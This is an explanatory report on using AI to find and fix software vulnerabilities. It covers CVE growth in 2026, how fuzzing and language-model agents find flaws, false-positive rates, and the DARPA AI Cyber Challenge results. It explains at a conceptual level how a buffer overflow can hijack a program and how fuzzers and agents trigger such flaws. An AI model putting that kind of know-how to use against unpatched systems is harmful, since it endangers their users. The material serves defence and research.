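# Using AI to clear software vulnerability backlogs before attackers gain the same capabilities

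## What a vulnerability backlog is and how a flaw gets fixed

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that someone can use to make the program do what it should not, such as hand over private data or run a stranger's commands. Removing these flaws has always taken longer than creating them. Many remain unnoticed by defenders. The people responsible for the software know about others but have not yet fixed them. Still others have a fix that is not installed on the machines that need it. Each of these three groups is a vulnerability backlog.

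Vulnerability backlogs began to grow much faster in 2026. Since April, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Attackers can use the same kind of system to look for ways in, so defenders have reason to hurry. Most of their delays come after someone has found the flaw.

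### A flaw in a file reader

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small library for opening scanned documents. (A library is code that programmers include in their programs instead of writing their own.) Each scan can have a caption of up to 64 bytes under the file format, so the programmer set aside 64 bytes of memory to hold it. Each file also records the length of its caption, and the code reads that number and copies that many bytes.

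This works with a normal file, but someone can make a file that states a caption length of 4,000 bytes. The program then copies 4,000 bytes into a space meant for 64, and the extra 3,936 overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. Usually the program crashes. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the next instruction the program will run, and then someone who chooses the extra bytes carefully can control what the computer does. The code is missing one line that checks whether the stated length is more than 64 before copying starts.

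That missing comparison is the vulnerability. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability more broadly as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The doctored file is an exploit, working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. The added line is a patch. Until the library's maker releases the patch, the flaw is a zero-day. After that, it is an n-day for as long as some machines lack the patch.

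The flaw may also get a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which is an entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. People also use "CVE" for the entry's identifier, the whole catalogue or the programme, but here it means one entry.

### From mistake to installed repair

Suppose a contributor wrote the caption code twelve years ago. The volunteer who read it through and accepted it was the project's maintainer, the person who reviews and accepts changes to open-source code, often without pay. Neither of them considered that the stated length could be false. The flaw caused no known harm for twelve years.

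A researcher then finds the flaw. The CERT/CC guide distinguishes the finder from the reporter, who notifies the software's maker, though one person often does both jobs. In this case, the researcher writes privately to the maintainer, attaches a file that crashes the library, and agrees to keep the flaw secret while the maintainer prepares a fix. This process is called coordinated disclosure. If the reporter gets no answer or needs to notify many companies at once, a third party such as CERT/CC can step in as coordinator.

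The maintainer first triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, whether it is new, and how bad it is. That means reproducing the crash, looking for earlier reports of the same bug, and working out whether an outsider could get this code to process a hostile file. Many reports fail at this point. CERT/CC warns that some leave out what a developer needs to reproduce the problem, and some describe a flaw that already has a fix on the way. Valid reports may also wait, because a development team rarely has time for all of them when they arrive.

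The line of code is simple to fix, but the maintainer has to decide how to handle captions that are too long. Suppose some scanners have for years written 70-byte captions, which overran the 64-byte limit by six bytes but happened not to overwrite anything important. A patch that rejects every overlong caption would lock people out of their own archives, while one that cuts captions at 64 bytes would lose text. After choosing, the maintainer writes the change for each supported version of the library, tests it, releases it and publishes an advisory. An organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers assigns one to the flaw.

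The new version of our library doesn't protect users until it reaches the products they use. The library is built into a mail program that previews attachments, a hospital's document archive and an office scanner, and the companies behind these products must each add the new version, test it and ship their own update. The mail program then updates itself overnight. The hospital's administrators try the new archive on a spare system before using it with patient records. The scanner stays vulnerable until someone remembers to update its software.

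A post on DSHR's Blog (May 2026) lists nine steps from the maintainers' evaluation of a report to the replacement of the vulnerable product, and divides them among maintainers, product makers and system administrators. It claims that language models help with none of these steps. That claim was too broad, because the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had noted three months earlier that AI companies were announcing agents meant to fix flaws as well as find them. The nine steps are still a good list of the points where a person has to check and approve something.

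Patch latency is the time from when a flaw becomes known to when a repair is installed. It includes the patch gap, which runs from when the maintainer publishes the new version to when users install it. During the patch gap, attackers can compare the new version with the old one, work out the flaw from what changed, and target users who haven't updated. Warning every product maker in secret before publication would shorten the gap, but the CERT/CC guide notes that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party and each additional week of secrecy.

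### Three backlogs

The first backlog consists of undiscovered flaws, which nobody can count directly. In an abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway traces them to decades of "technical debt", the accumulated result of an industry putting quick deployment ahead of secure design. The second backlog consists of flaws that someone has reported but no one has fixed. The third consists of fixes that are publicly available but not yet installed on the affected machines.

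Reducing one backlog adds to the next. Suppose an AI tool finds 40 real flaws in the scan library over a weekend. There are now 40 fewer undiscovered flaws, but the maintainer, who has a job and a family, can check and repair only two a week, so the queue will take 20 weeks to clear. If a company lends the project some engineers and they clear the queue in two weeks, the work passes to the hospital's administrators, who have to install the fixes.

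The number of tasks also changes from one stage to the next. Forty flaws produce 40 reports, but the maintainer may put all 40 fixes into a single release. If five products contain the library and each runs on 10,000 machines, that release requires 50,000 installations. Batching fixes reduces the work for the people who install them but delays the earliest fixes until the release is ready.

In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every kind of software once AI-driven discovery of flaws began, Computer Weekly reported. Bank of America later brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, Hendrix and Faler note, and in October and November flaws in the widely used languages PHP and Java forced administrators everywhere to apply emergency patches.

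Each step toward fixing a flaw changes who knows about it. An attacker must find an undiscovered flaw before using it. Only a few people know about a reported flaw, but once a patch is published, anyone who reads it can learn about the flaw. The danger from a single flaw can therefore rise as defenders work on it, and it falls away only on the machines that get the repair. This makes discovery by itself a poor measure of how much safer anyone has become. Leaving old flaws alone is still risky. As the CERT/CC guide puts it, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too," and AI systems increase the number of people who can.

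### What 100,000 CVEs measure

The technology news site The Register reported that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, had 109,348 records for 2026 and 47,801 for 2025 when it was last updated on 5 December. Nearly all of the increase came after the spring.

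| Month | CVEs published in 2025 | CVEs published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 |

Dror Poleg, who charts the same kind of monthly total, points out that a CVE count measures reporting activity. It depends on how many people are looking for flaws, how many organisations have authority to issue records, and how readily they file them. The right-hand column therefore doesn't by itself show that software is getting worse. Flaws are also counted by date of publication, so our caption flaw would count towards 2026 although it is twelve years old.

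CVE records do not always correspond one-to-one with flaws, although the catalogue is meant to work that way. jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026) compares the 48,175 CVEs published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that VulnDB, a commercial database, logged for that year, and concludes that at least 4,000 of the CVEs did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Some researchers collect several identifiers for one bug that appears in near-identical copies of hobby software. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, issues identifiers for ordinary bug fixes, reasoning that "any bug could be a security bug". The catalogue also misses many flaws, as VulnDB holds more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE.

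Most of the rise in the first four months of 2026 was paperwork. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found publications running 46% above a February forecast and traced the excess mainly to two organisations. The larger of them, the code-hosting company GitHub, published 785 CVEs in January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, largely because its staff were assigning identifiers to existing advisories. Gamblin expected less than 1% of the CVEs the two would publish in the rest of the year to need immediate action, and raised the full-year forecast to 65,632.

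Epoch AI's running total passed that forecast in September, when 14,922 records appeared and Gamblin had projected 5,736. GitHub's filing cannot explain a gap that large. Microsoft's monthly releases suggest that the cause is discovery, because they come from one company that was already cataloguing its flaws. They averaged about 100 advisories a month before June, then reached 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the network company Cisco. So the count for the second half of the year reflects a real jump in the number of flaws that people and their AI tools are finding.

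The number of flaws doesn't show how much danger they pose. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). The same article reports that published CVEs rose 105% over a year, while additions to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of known exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%.

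These low figures need some care. Talos gave the October number on the day Microsoft released the patches, so it excludes attackers who learned of a flaw from the patch itself. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers logged 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. The researchers attribute the increase more to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits than to a flood of new zero-days. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several catalogues, shows 674 newly listed exploited flaws for the same eight months, so the count depends on who compiles it.

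In Epoch AI's data, the share of records rated high or critical in severity rose from 41% in November 2025 to 46% in November 2026, so the new finds are not mostly minor flaws. But a severity rating only describes what a flaw would allow if someone used it. It doesn't show whether anyone will, or whether the vulnerable machine is reachable.

A CVE count is best read as the number of flaws moving through the repair process over a period, not the number waiting to be fixed. Under coordinated disclosure, the record usually appears along with the repair, so each entry tends to mark a flaw that no longer needs a fix but whose update still has to be installed. A record year for CVEs is therefore partly a record year for repairs, and it brings a very heavy workload for the people who install them. The count leaves out flaws still under private discussion, including many from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's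 programme to give selected organisations early use of Mythos.

### Who gets there first

An AI system that can find the caption flaw's missing comparison for the maintainer can also find it for a thief. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that, because both sides share this capability, it is uncertain which gains more. Their report also described an imbalance between the two sides once a flaw is found. Defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, because a bad change can stop a hospital. Attackers don't have this worry, and a thief whose exploit fails can try again on another machine.

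The outcome then depends on two lengths of time. One is the head start, the period between defenders' first use of an AI capability and attackers' effective use of it. The other is patch latency, the time from discovering a flaw to installing the fix on the last important machine. Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers have an equivalent, and immediately find a flaw that takes nine months to patch everywhere important. Attackers then have three months in which they can find and exploit the flaw on machines that are still unpatched. Slower growth in AI capability might lengthen the head start. Faster triage, repair and installation would reduce patch latency, by an amount that depends on which steps take the most time.

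## How fuzzing and language models find flaws in code

The caption flaw in the scan library lasted twelve years because nobody who read the code considered that a file might give a false length. Software can find such a flaw in two ways. A fuzzer runs the library on millions of damaged files and records the ones that make it fail. An AI agent reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be and tests the guess. The two methods miss different flaws, so some security teams use them together.

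### Fuzzing the scan library

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. A library runs only when another program calls it, so someone first writes a harness, a small program that passes each block of bytes from the fuzzer to the library as if it were a scanned document. The fuzzer also needs some starting inputs, which here could be ten ordinary scans, including one with a 20-byte caption.

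The fuzzer then mutates these files at random by flipping bits, deleting or repeating blocks of bytes, and joining half of one file to half of another. The library rejects most of the results after a few bytes. To get further into the code, modern fuzzers use coverage feedback. The compiler adds a counter to each branch of the program, and the fuzzer reads the counters after every run. If a mutated file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it again. For example, one file gets past the header check, a variant of it reaches the page list, and a variant of that reaches the code for captions.

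Suppose the format stores the length of a caption in two bytes. Flipping one bit in the first byte can change a length of 20 to 276. The library then copies 276 bytes into a space meant for 64 and overwrites the next 212 bytes of memory.

If the program doesn't need those 212 bytes, it finishes normally and the fuzzer ignores the file. People therefore fuzz a version of the library that contains a sanitizer, a set of extra checks added by the compiler. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone and stops the program at the first attempt to access it. In this example, the program crashes at the 65th byte, and AddressSanitizer prints the line responsible and the chain of function calls that led to it.

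A night of fuzzing could produce 900 files that all crash the program at the same line. The fuzzer groups them by comparing the chains of function calls that led to each crash, so the maintainer gets one report instead of 900. The fuzzer may still report one flaw more than once, because the same flaw can crash a program in several places.

### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer only tests code that its harness reaches. If the harness for the scan library counts pages but never loads captions, no amount of fuzzing will find our flaw.

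Strict input formats also hinder fuzzing. Suppose every scan ended with a checksum, a number calculated from all the other bytes in the file. Almost any random change would make the checksum wrong, and the library would reject the file before reading the caption. Similarly, a random change to a database query usually breaks the rules of the query language.

Logic errors are even harder to find. If the library opened password-protected scans without asking for the password, nothing would crash and no sanitizer would report an error. Someone would have to know what the program is supposed to do to notice the problem.

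Coverage feedback can also mislead fuzzers. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel that appeared only when one part of the network code added a device at a particular moment while another part was sending data. Fuzzers spend little time on code that has stopped producing new coverage, and this flaw produced none until that timing occurred. It remained in the kernel from January 2022 to March 2026, although Google had been fuzzing the kernel continuously since 2016.

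### Letting a model write the harness

In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects. By late 2024, it had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Google (2024). But people had to write the harnesses, and much of the code had none.

Google's engineers split the job into five steps: draft a harness, repair it until it compiles, run it and correct obvious mistakes, run it for longer and work out the cause of any crash, and fix the flaw. A language model could do the first two steps in August 2023 and the first four by November 2024. Most of the improvement came from two changes. The engineers put more of each project's code into the prompt, including function definitions and existing tests, so the model had fewer details to invent. They also fed the results of each run back to the model so it could revise its harness.

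The new harnesses reached more than 370,000 lines of code that OSS-Fuzz had never tested, across 272 projects. In one project, coverage went from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses exposed 26 new vulnerabilities in software that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One vulnerability was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet depends on. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google concluded that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. Another, in a library called cJSON, was in a function that already had a human-written harness. A second harness for the same function can find flaws the first one missed, because running a line of code once does not test it under every setting.

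Models can also supply the inputs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, found that the finalists had models write short Python scripts that produce inputs, instead of writing the inputs directly. A script works well for a format with a checksum. The model reads the code that checks the file, then writes a script that builds a scan with a caption of any length and calculates the matching checksum. Three teams also had models write complete input generators or grammars (sets of rules for producing valid files). Even when a model's input fails to trigger a flaw, the fuzzer can use it as a new starting point.

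AI-written harnesses can introduce errors. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that its tool found 15 real bugs but also caused 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes happened because the harness called an internal function before the library was ready for it, or gave it the wrong buffer size. A harness for our library could make the same mistake by allocating 32 bytes for a caption but passing 64 to the copying function as the buffer size. The program would then crash on a valid file because of the harness's error.

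Later tools did much better. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes a trial on 23 projects that produced 42 bug reports. Maintainers fixed 20 of the bugs, confirmed nine more and rejected two reports, with 11 still awaiting an answer. Model fees were about $800, or roughly $28 per confirmed bug, excluding computing time and staff. The tool ranked groups of functions by how dangerous they looked and wrote harnesses for the top five in each project. The next five produced no new memory errors, so stopping at the top five saved money without missing much.

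*Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports model fees of $1.34 to $6.25 per library for generating harnesses. Java programs signal errors by raising exceptions, many of them harmless, so a harness has to separate expected exceptions from real failures. In a 12-hour run, the generated harnesses produced 14 crashes, all of them real, though two came from the same bug.

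OSS-Fuzz has since begun the fifth step, sending some maintainers an AI-written fix along with the report. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), which announced the change, argued that fuzzing still has two advantages over agents that only read code: a false-positive rate close to zero and a lower cost, since most projects cannot afford to have a leading model scan a large codebase continuously.

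### An agent that reads the code

An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, write programs and run them. The model receives each tool's output and then chooses the next step. Bajaj and colleagues divide the work into five phases. The agent studies the target, decides which parts and which kinds of flaw to focus on, proposes a specific flaw, and tests the proposal. In the last phase, people or agents use the confirmed result, for instance to write a report or a patch.

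Suppose we give an agent the scan library, this time with the checksum. It starts with the code that opens files, because that code handles documents from strangers. In the caption function, it finds a number that comes from the file and controls how many bytes the program copies. The program never compares that number to 64. The agent writes a script that makes a scan with a 4,000-byte caption and runs the library on it.

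The library rejects the file because the checksum is wrong. The agent searches the code for the error message, finds the checksum calculation, adds it to the script and tries again. This time AddressSanitizer stops the program at the copy. The agent saves the file and AddressSanitizer's output, and adds an explanation of the missing check.

The agent may also test the title field, where the code copies text in the same way. A 4,000-byte title causes no crash because another function has already rejected long titles, so the agent rules out a flaw there. A model that had only read the code might have reported the title field as a second flaw.

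Bajaj and colleagues found a similar, real flaw in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. The code was meant to reuse a data structure if it was large enough, as a comment just above the line explained, but the comparison was reversed. Someone who knows what to look for can see the mistake at once by reading that line. To find it, a fuzzer would need a harness that called the function with buffers of several sizes while also controlling the data arriving over the network. The flaw shipped in macOS in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026.

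Agents and fuzzers can also divide the work on a single flaw. For the Linux timing flaw, an agent picked out the related functions and directed the fuzzer at them, and the fuzzer eventually hit the timing that caused a crash. The crash report did not make the cause clear, so the agent spent several more hours forming and testing explanations, with many failures, before it had a program that confirmed the cause.

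### From Big Sleep to the models of 2026

In autumn 2024 an agent called Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine. Google Project Zero (2024), a team of vulnerability researchers, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The team had given the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes, because models at the time did better with a specific starting point than with an open-ended search.

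Big Sleep's first test failed because it relied on an add-on that was missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent switched to a built-in feature and crashed the program with a one-line query. SQLite used -1 as a marker in a field that otherwise held column numbers. One function treated the marker as a real column number and wrote to memory before the start of a list. The developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release.

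The researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz had missed it because its harness left out the affected feature. They ran a fuzzer with a suitable target and the right keywords in the starting inputs, but it still did not find the flaw in 150 processor-hours. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

In summer 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. Techzine reported that Google's threat researchers had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use the flaw but could not identify it themselves.

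Progress after that was quick. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rated systems by how much work they left to people. In 2024, models mostly performed single steps in a process that people had designed. By mid-2025, some agents could find and prove flaws in a given program without help. Agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached the same level in April 2026, when Google's Chrome team confirmed flaws that one such agent had reported.

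The Chrome team built its own agent in early 2026. One of its first finds was a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let a hijacked part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes several later improvements. A second agent, the "critic", reviews the findings with a separate context. Developers also write files explaining which parts of the browser should trust which, which gives the models some of the information they need to recognise a logic error. The team scans the same code repeatedly, because a model can miss a flaw on one pass and find it on the next. It still uses fuzzing, which it considers especially good at finding bugs that depend on a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

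This work does not require the newest models. Bajaj and colleagues found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel using general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which were less specialised in security than Mythos. They got the best results by taking an agent through separate steps instead of asking it to find vulnerabilities all at once.

### How many of the findings are real

The published results vary widely, but the recent ones are mostly good. Below, the figures for agents come from Lbath and colleagues, and the other figures come from the harness experiments described above.

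| Tool | Date | Method | Share of findings that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | May 2025 | Agent | 94% |
| XBOW | June 2025 | Agent | 72% of 886 |
| HarnessAgent | December 2025 | Fuzzing with AI-written harnesses | 26% of 58 |
| Java harness generator | March 2026 | Fuzzing with AI-written harnesses | 100% of 14 |
| Quartet-Fuzz | May 2026 | Fuzzing with AI-written harnesses | 94% of 31 |
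| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Agent | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | October 2026 | Agent | 94.5% |

These percentages cover only what each tool reported, so a tool that missed most of the flaws in a program could still score well. They also come from teams that built or tested their systems carefully, but maintainers receive reports from anyone with a chatbot. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only about 5% of reports in 2025 were valid.

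AI-written bug reports have improved. Josh Aas recalled in Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that a project receiving such reports in 2025 could expect most of them to be "slop". By July 2026, Aas thought there was "probably a real bug there worth looking at", though the reports still often got the severity wrong. Lbath and colleagues note that the maintainer of curl, who had complained loudly in 2025, was describing a high volume of good reports by October 2026.

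This improvement comes partly from better models and partly from requiring a proof of vulnerability, an input that reliably triggers the flaw. A written report can sound convincing and still be wrong, as with the title field in our library, and the maintainer may need an hour to find the check that makes the code safe. If the report includes the input as a file, the maintainer can run the library on it and see whether it crashes, and the agent can do the same before sending the report. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on five web applications and found many false positives when the models worked from source code. It concluded that controlling these false positives required confirming findings with a fixed, repeatable check.

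*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) applies the same principle to testing models, using 77 real flaws from 43 open-source projects. A model gets the source code and a harness, with no description of the flaw, and has 30 minutes to produce an input that triggers one. The benchmark runs every input three times, because some crashes happen only occasionally, and uses a sanitizer to check whether the input triggered a flaw.

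A crash is good evidence of a flaw only if the harness uses the library as a real program would. All 43 of HarnessAgent's false crashes came from runnable harnesses. A crash also doesn't show whether an attacker could get a hostile file to the vulnerable code in a finished product, which is one reason a correct report can overstate the danger.

### Are AI-found flaws more serious?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the analysis of exploited flaws that Greig reported on, also compares flaws that AI probably found with all the others. Mascellino (2026) reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that half of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's analysts rated 58%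 of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

That leaves about 3% for high risk in both groups, so AI-found flaws were more often medium than low but no more likely to reach the top category. An analyst told Greig that Google reserves that category for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and on a wide scale, with a direct effect and no major obstacle. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). But total disclosures doubled over the same months, so the high-risk share rose only from 2.6% to 3.3%.

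Google attributes the difference largely to where researchers aim their agents. They tend to choose critical systems, where a flaw is more likely to matter, instead of scanning everything. For example, an agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

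Lbath and colleagues partly removed this effect by comparing CVE records that credit an AI system with other records from the same issuers, and so often about the same companies' products. The two groups had about the same share of high and critical ratings throughout 2026. Lbath and colleagues used the standard public severity scores and Google used its own, so the results are not directly comparable. The similar shares still fit Google's explanation that the choice of target matters more than the tool.

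Both comparisons depend on knowing which flaws AI found, but few records include that information. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 records crediting an AI system in 2025 and 2,290 between January and October 2026, which was still less than 3% of all records from that period. Google also warned that public data undercounts AI-found flaws.

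## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The practical way to count the flaws a tool misses is to plant a known number in the code. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, did this on a large scale in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair vulnerabilities without human help, and ran them on well-known open-source programs in which the organisers had hidden flaws.

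DARPA had run a similar contest from 2014 to 2016, but on simplified programs written for an artificial operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge used software that matters to hospitals and energy companies. It also required the finalists to publish their systems as open source, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report on the winning entry.

### From 42 teams to seven

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024. Their systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and repaired 15. DARPA (2024) announced that the best seven teams received $2 million each to prepare for the final.

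The final took place in summer 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. Nobody could intervene in a system once the round had begun. The organisers released 53 challenges, each built from a real project in C or Java. The projects in the scored challenges ranged from an image-data library with 16,000 lines of code to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million.

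Challenges came in two forms. A "full scan" gave each system a whole codebase and 12 hours to search it, as if the maintainer were about to release a new version. A "delta scan" also included a recent change to the code and allowed six hours. The flaws in delta scans are easier to find because they are probably in or near the change. Delta scans contained 30 of the 63 scored flaws, in changes of between 163 and 1,407 lines.

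The organisers supplied the harnesses and wrote most of the flaws by hand. They based the flaws on old bugs but did not copy them, so that a model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. The systems also had to judge 13 security alerts of the kind that automatic code checkers produce, five of which were false.

### How the scoring worked

A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points, a repair up to six, and a correct verdict on an alert up to one. The value fell steadily with time, to half at the deadline:

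points = full value × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × time allowed))

Suppose a system proves the caption flaw at the start of a six-hour challenge and submits a repair after three hours. It earns 2 points for the proof and 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 for the repair. It can then submit a "bundle" linking the two, which earns half their combined value, or 3.25 points, for a total of 9.75. A bundle that links the wrong items loses points because a maintainer who trusted it would waste time.

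The organisers then multiplied each challenge's score by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. This left teams room to experiment, but large numbers of bad guesses would significantly reduce their scores.

The organisers tested each repair against their own proofs of the flaw and every proof that any team had submitted for it. They counted further repairs for an already repaired flaw as inaccurate, but did not apply an accuracy penalty to duplicate proofs.

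### What the systems found and repaired

Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, compared with two hours in the semifinal.

The systems found 54 of the planted flaws, which is reported as either 77% or 86% of the total. The 77% figure uses the total of 70 given in Carney's award-ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and the 86% figure uses DARPA's later correction to 63. The missing seven probably belonged to five challenges that had no harnesses. Zhang and colleagues leave those challenges out of their study of the contest because the organisers could not score them. The correction also raises the share of flaws repaired from 61% to 68%. DARPA's page describes the 68% as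 a share of the flaws identified, but it is a share of all 63; the systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found.

The widely quoted cost of $152 per successful task is probably based on a count that includes duplicates. Carney counts any successful proof, repair, alert verdict or bundle as a task and puts total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The tallies in Zhang and colleagues, which exclude duplicates, add up to about 430 correct submissions, or more than $800 each.

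Trail of Bits, the security company that came second, spent $39,600 and found 28 flaws, 19 of which it repaired (Trail of Bits, 2025). That is about $2,100 per repair, including the cost of searching but excluding two years of engineering.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 repairs, all in Java. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25, and Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers hired to check the findings reproduced 27.

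Not all of these were security problems. Of the 15 Java flaws in the list of 25, 14 crashed a program by making it run out of memory or nest its function calls too deeply. Such crashes can matter in a server, but the documentation for Apache POI, a library for reading office files, tells programmers to expect any kind of error from a bad document. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other flaws, and some projects had fixed theirs before the report arrived.

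### Why Atlantis won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis, which scored almost as much as the next two systems combined. The table's scores, submission counts and spending come from Zhang and colleagues, and its overall accuracy figures come from Carney.

| System | Score | Submissions correct | Correct proofs | Correct repairs | Spending |
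|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 91% | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 89% | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 44% | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 54% | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 95% | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 89% | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

The top three systems had quite different designs. Atlantis combined three separate bug-finding systems with a group of repair agents. Team Atlanta explained that the parts shared as little as possible so that if one failed, the rest could keep running. Trail of Bits built Buttercup as a fixed series of small tasks and used mid-priced models only where ordinary tools fell short. RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, gave its agents the most freedom. The agents listed suspected flaws and tried to prove and repair each one.

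Most of Atlantis's lead came from staying active throughout the competition. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Buttercup showed no activity after the third phase and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. Many of the later flaws were easy to find, so a working system could score points with basic methods. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic methods would have finished in the top three.

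Buttercup took second place over RoboDuck because its submissions were more accurate. RoboDuck had more correct proofs and repairs, and led 227.0 points to 220.0 before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy while Buttercup lost 0.6. Only 20 of RoboDuck's 63 counted repairs were correct. Theori had allowed it to submit repairs for flaws it could not prove, and three such repairs in the final were correct. Atlantis could do this too, but its team decided against the risk. However, most of RoboDuck's errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was generating repairs in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

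Ordinary programming mistakes badly hurt other teams' results. BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis, but a bug in the code that submitted its repairs left it with only three repairs. Lacrosse produced its 1,200 proofs of one flaw and then ran out of resources. Atlantis failed on every Apache POI challenge, and its team caught a potentially more serious mistake only hours before the deadline. To protect harnesses, the system skipped repairs in any file with "fuzz" in its path, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects.

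Each system ran in the final only once, so the ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best method for finding flaws. It is better evidence of which teams could keep a system running unattended for six days, a problem that a company scanning its code every night would also face.

### What ordinary fuzzing could have found

Zhang and colleagues later tested the 63 planted flaws without language models, using parallel fuzzing, in which many fuzzers run at once and share useful inputs. Each harness got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and a flaw counted as findable if any of three runs triggered it. Subtraction gives the last column of the table.

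| Language | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing | Found only by the competing systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

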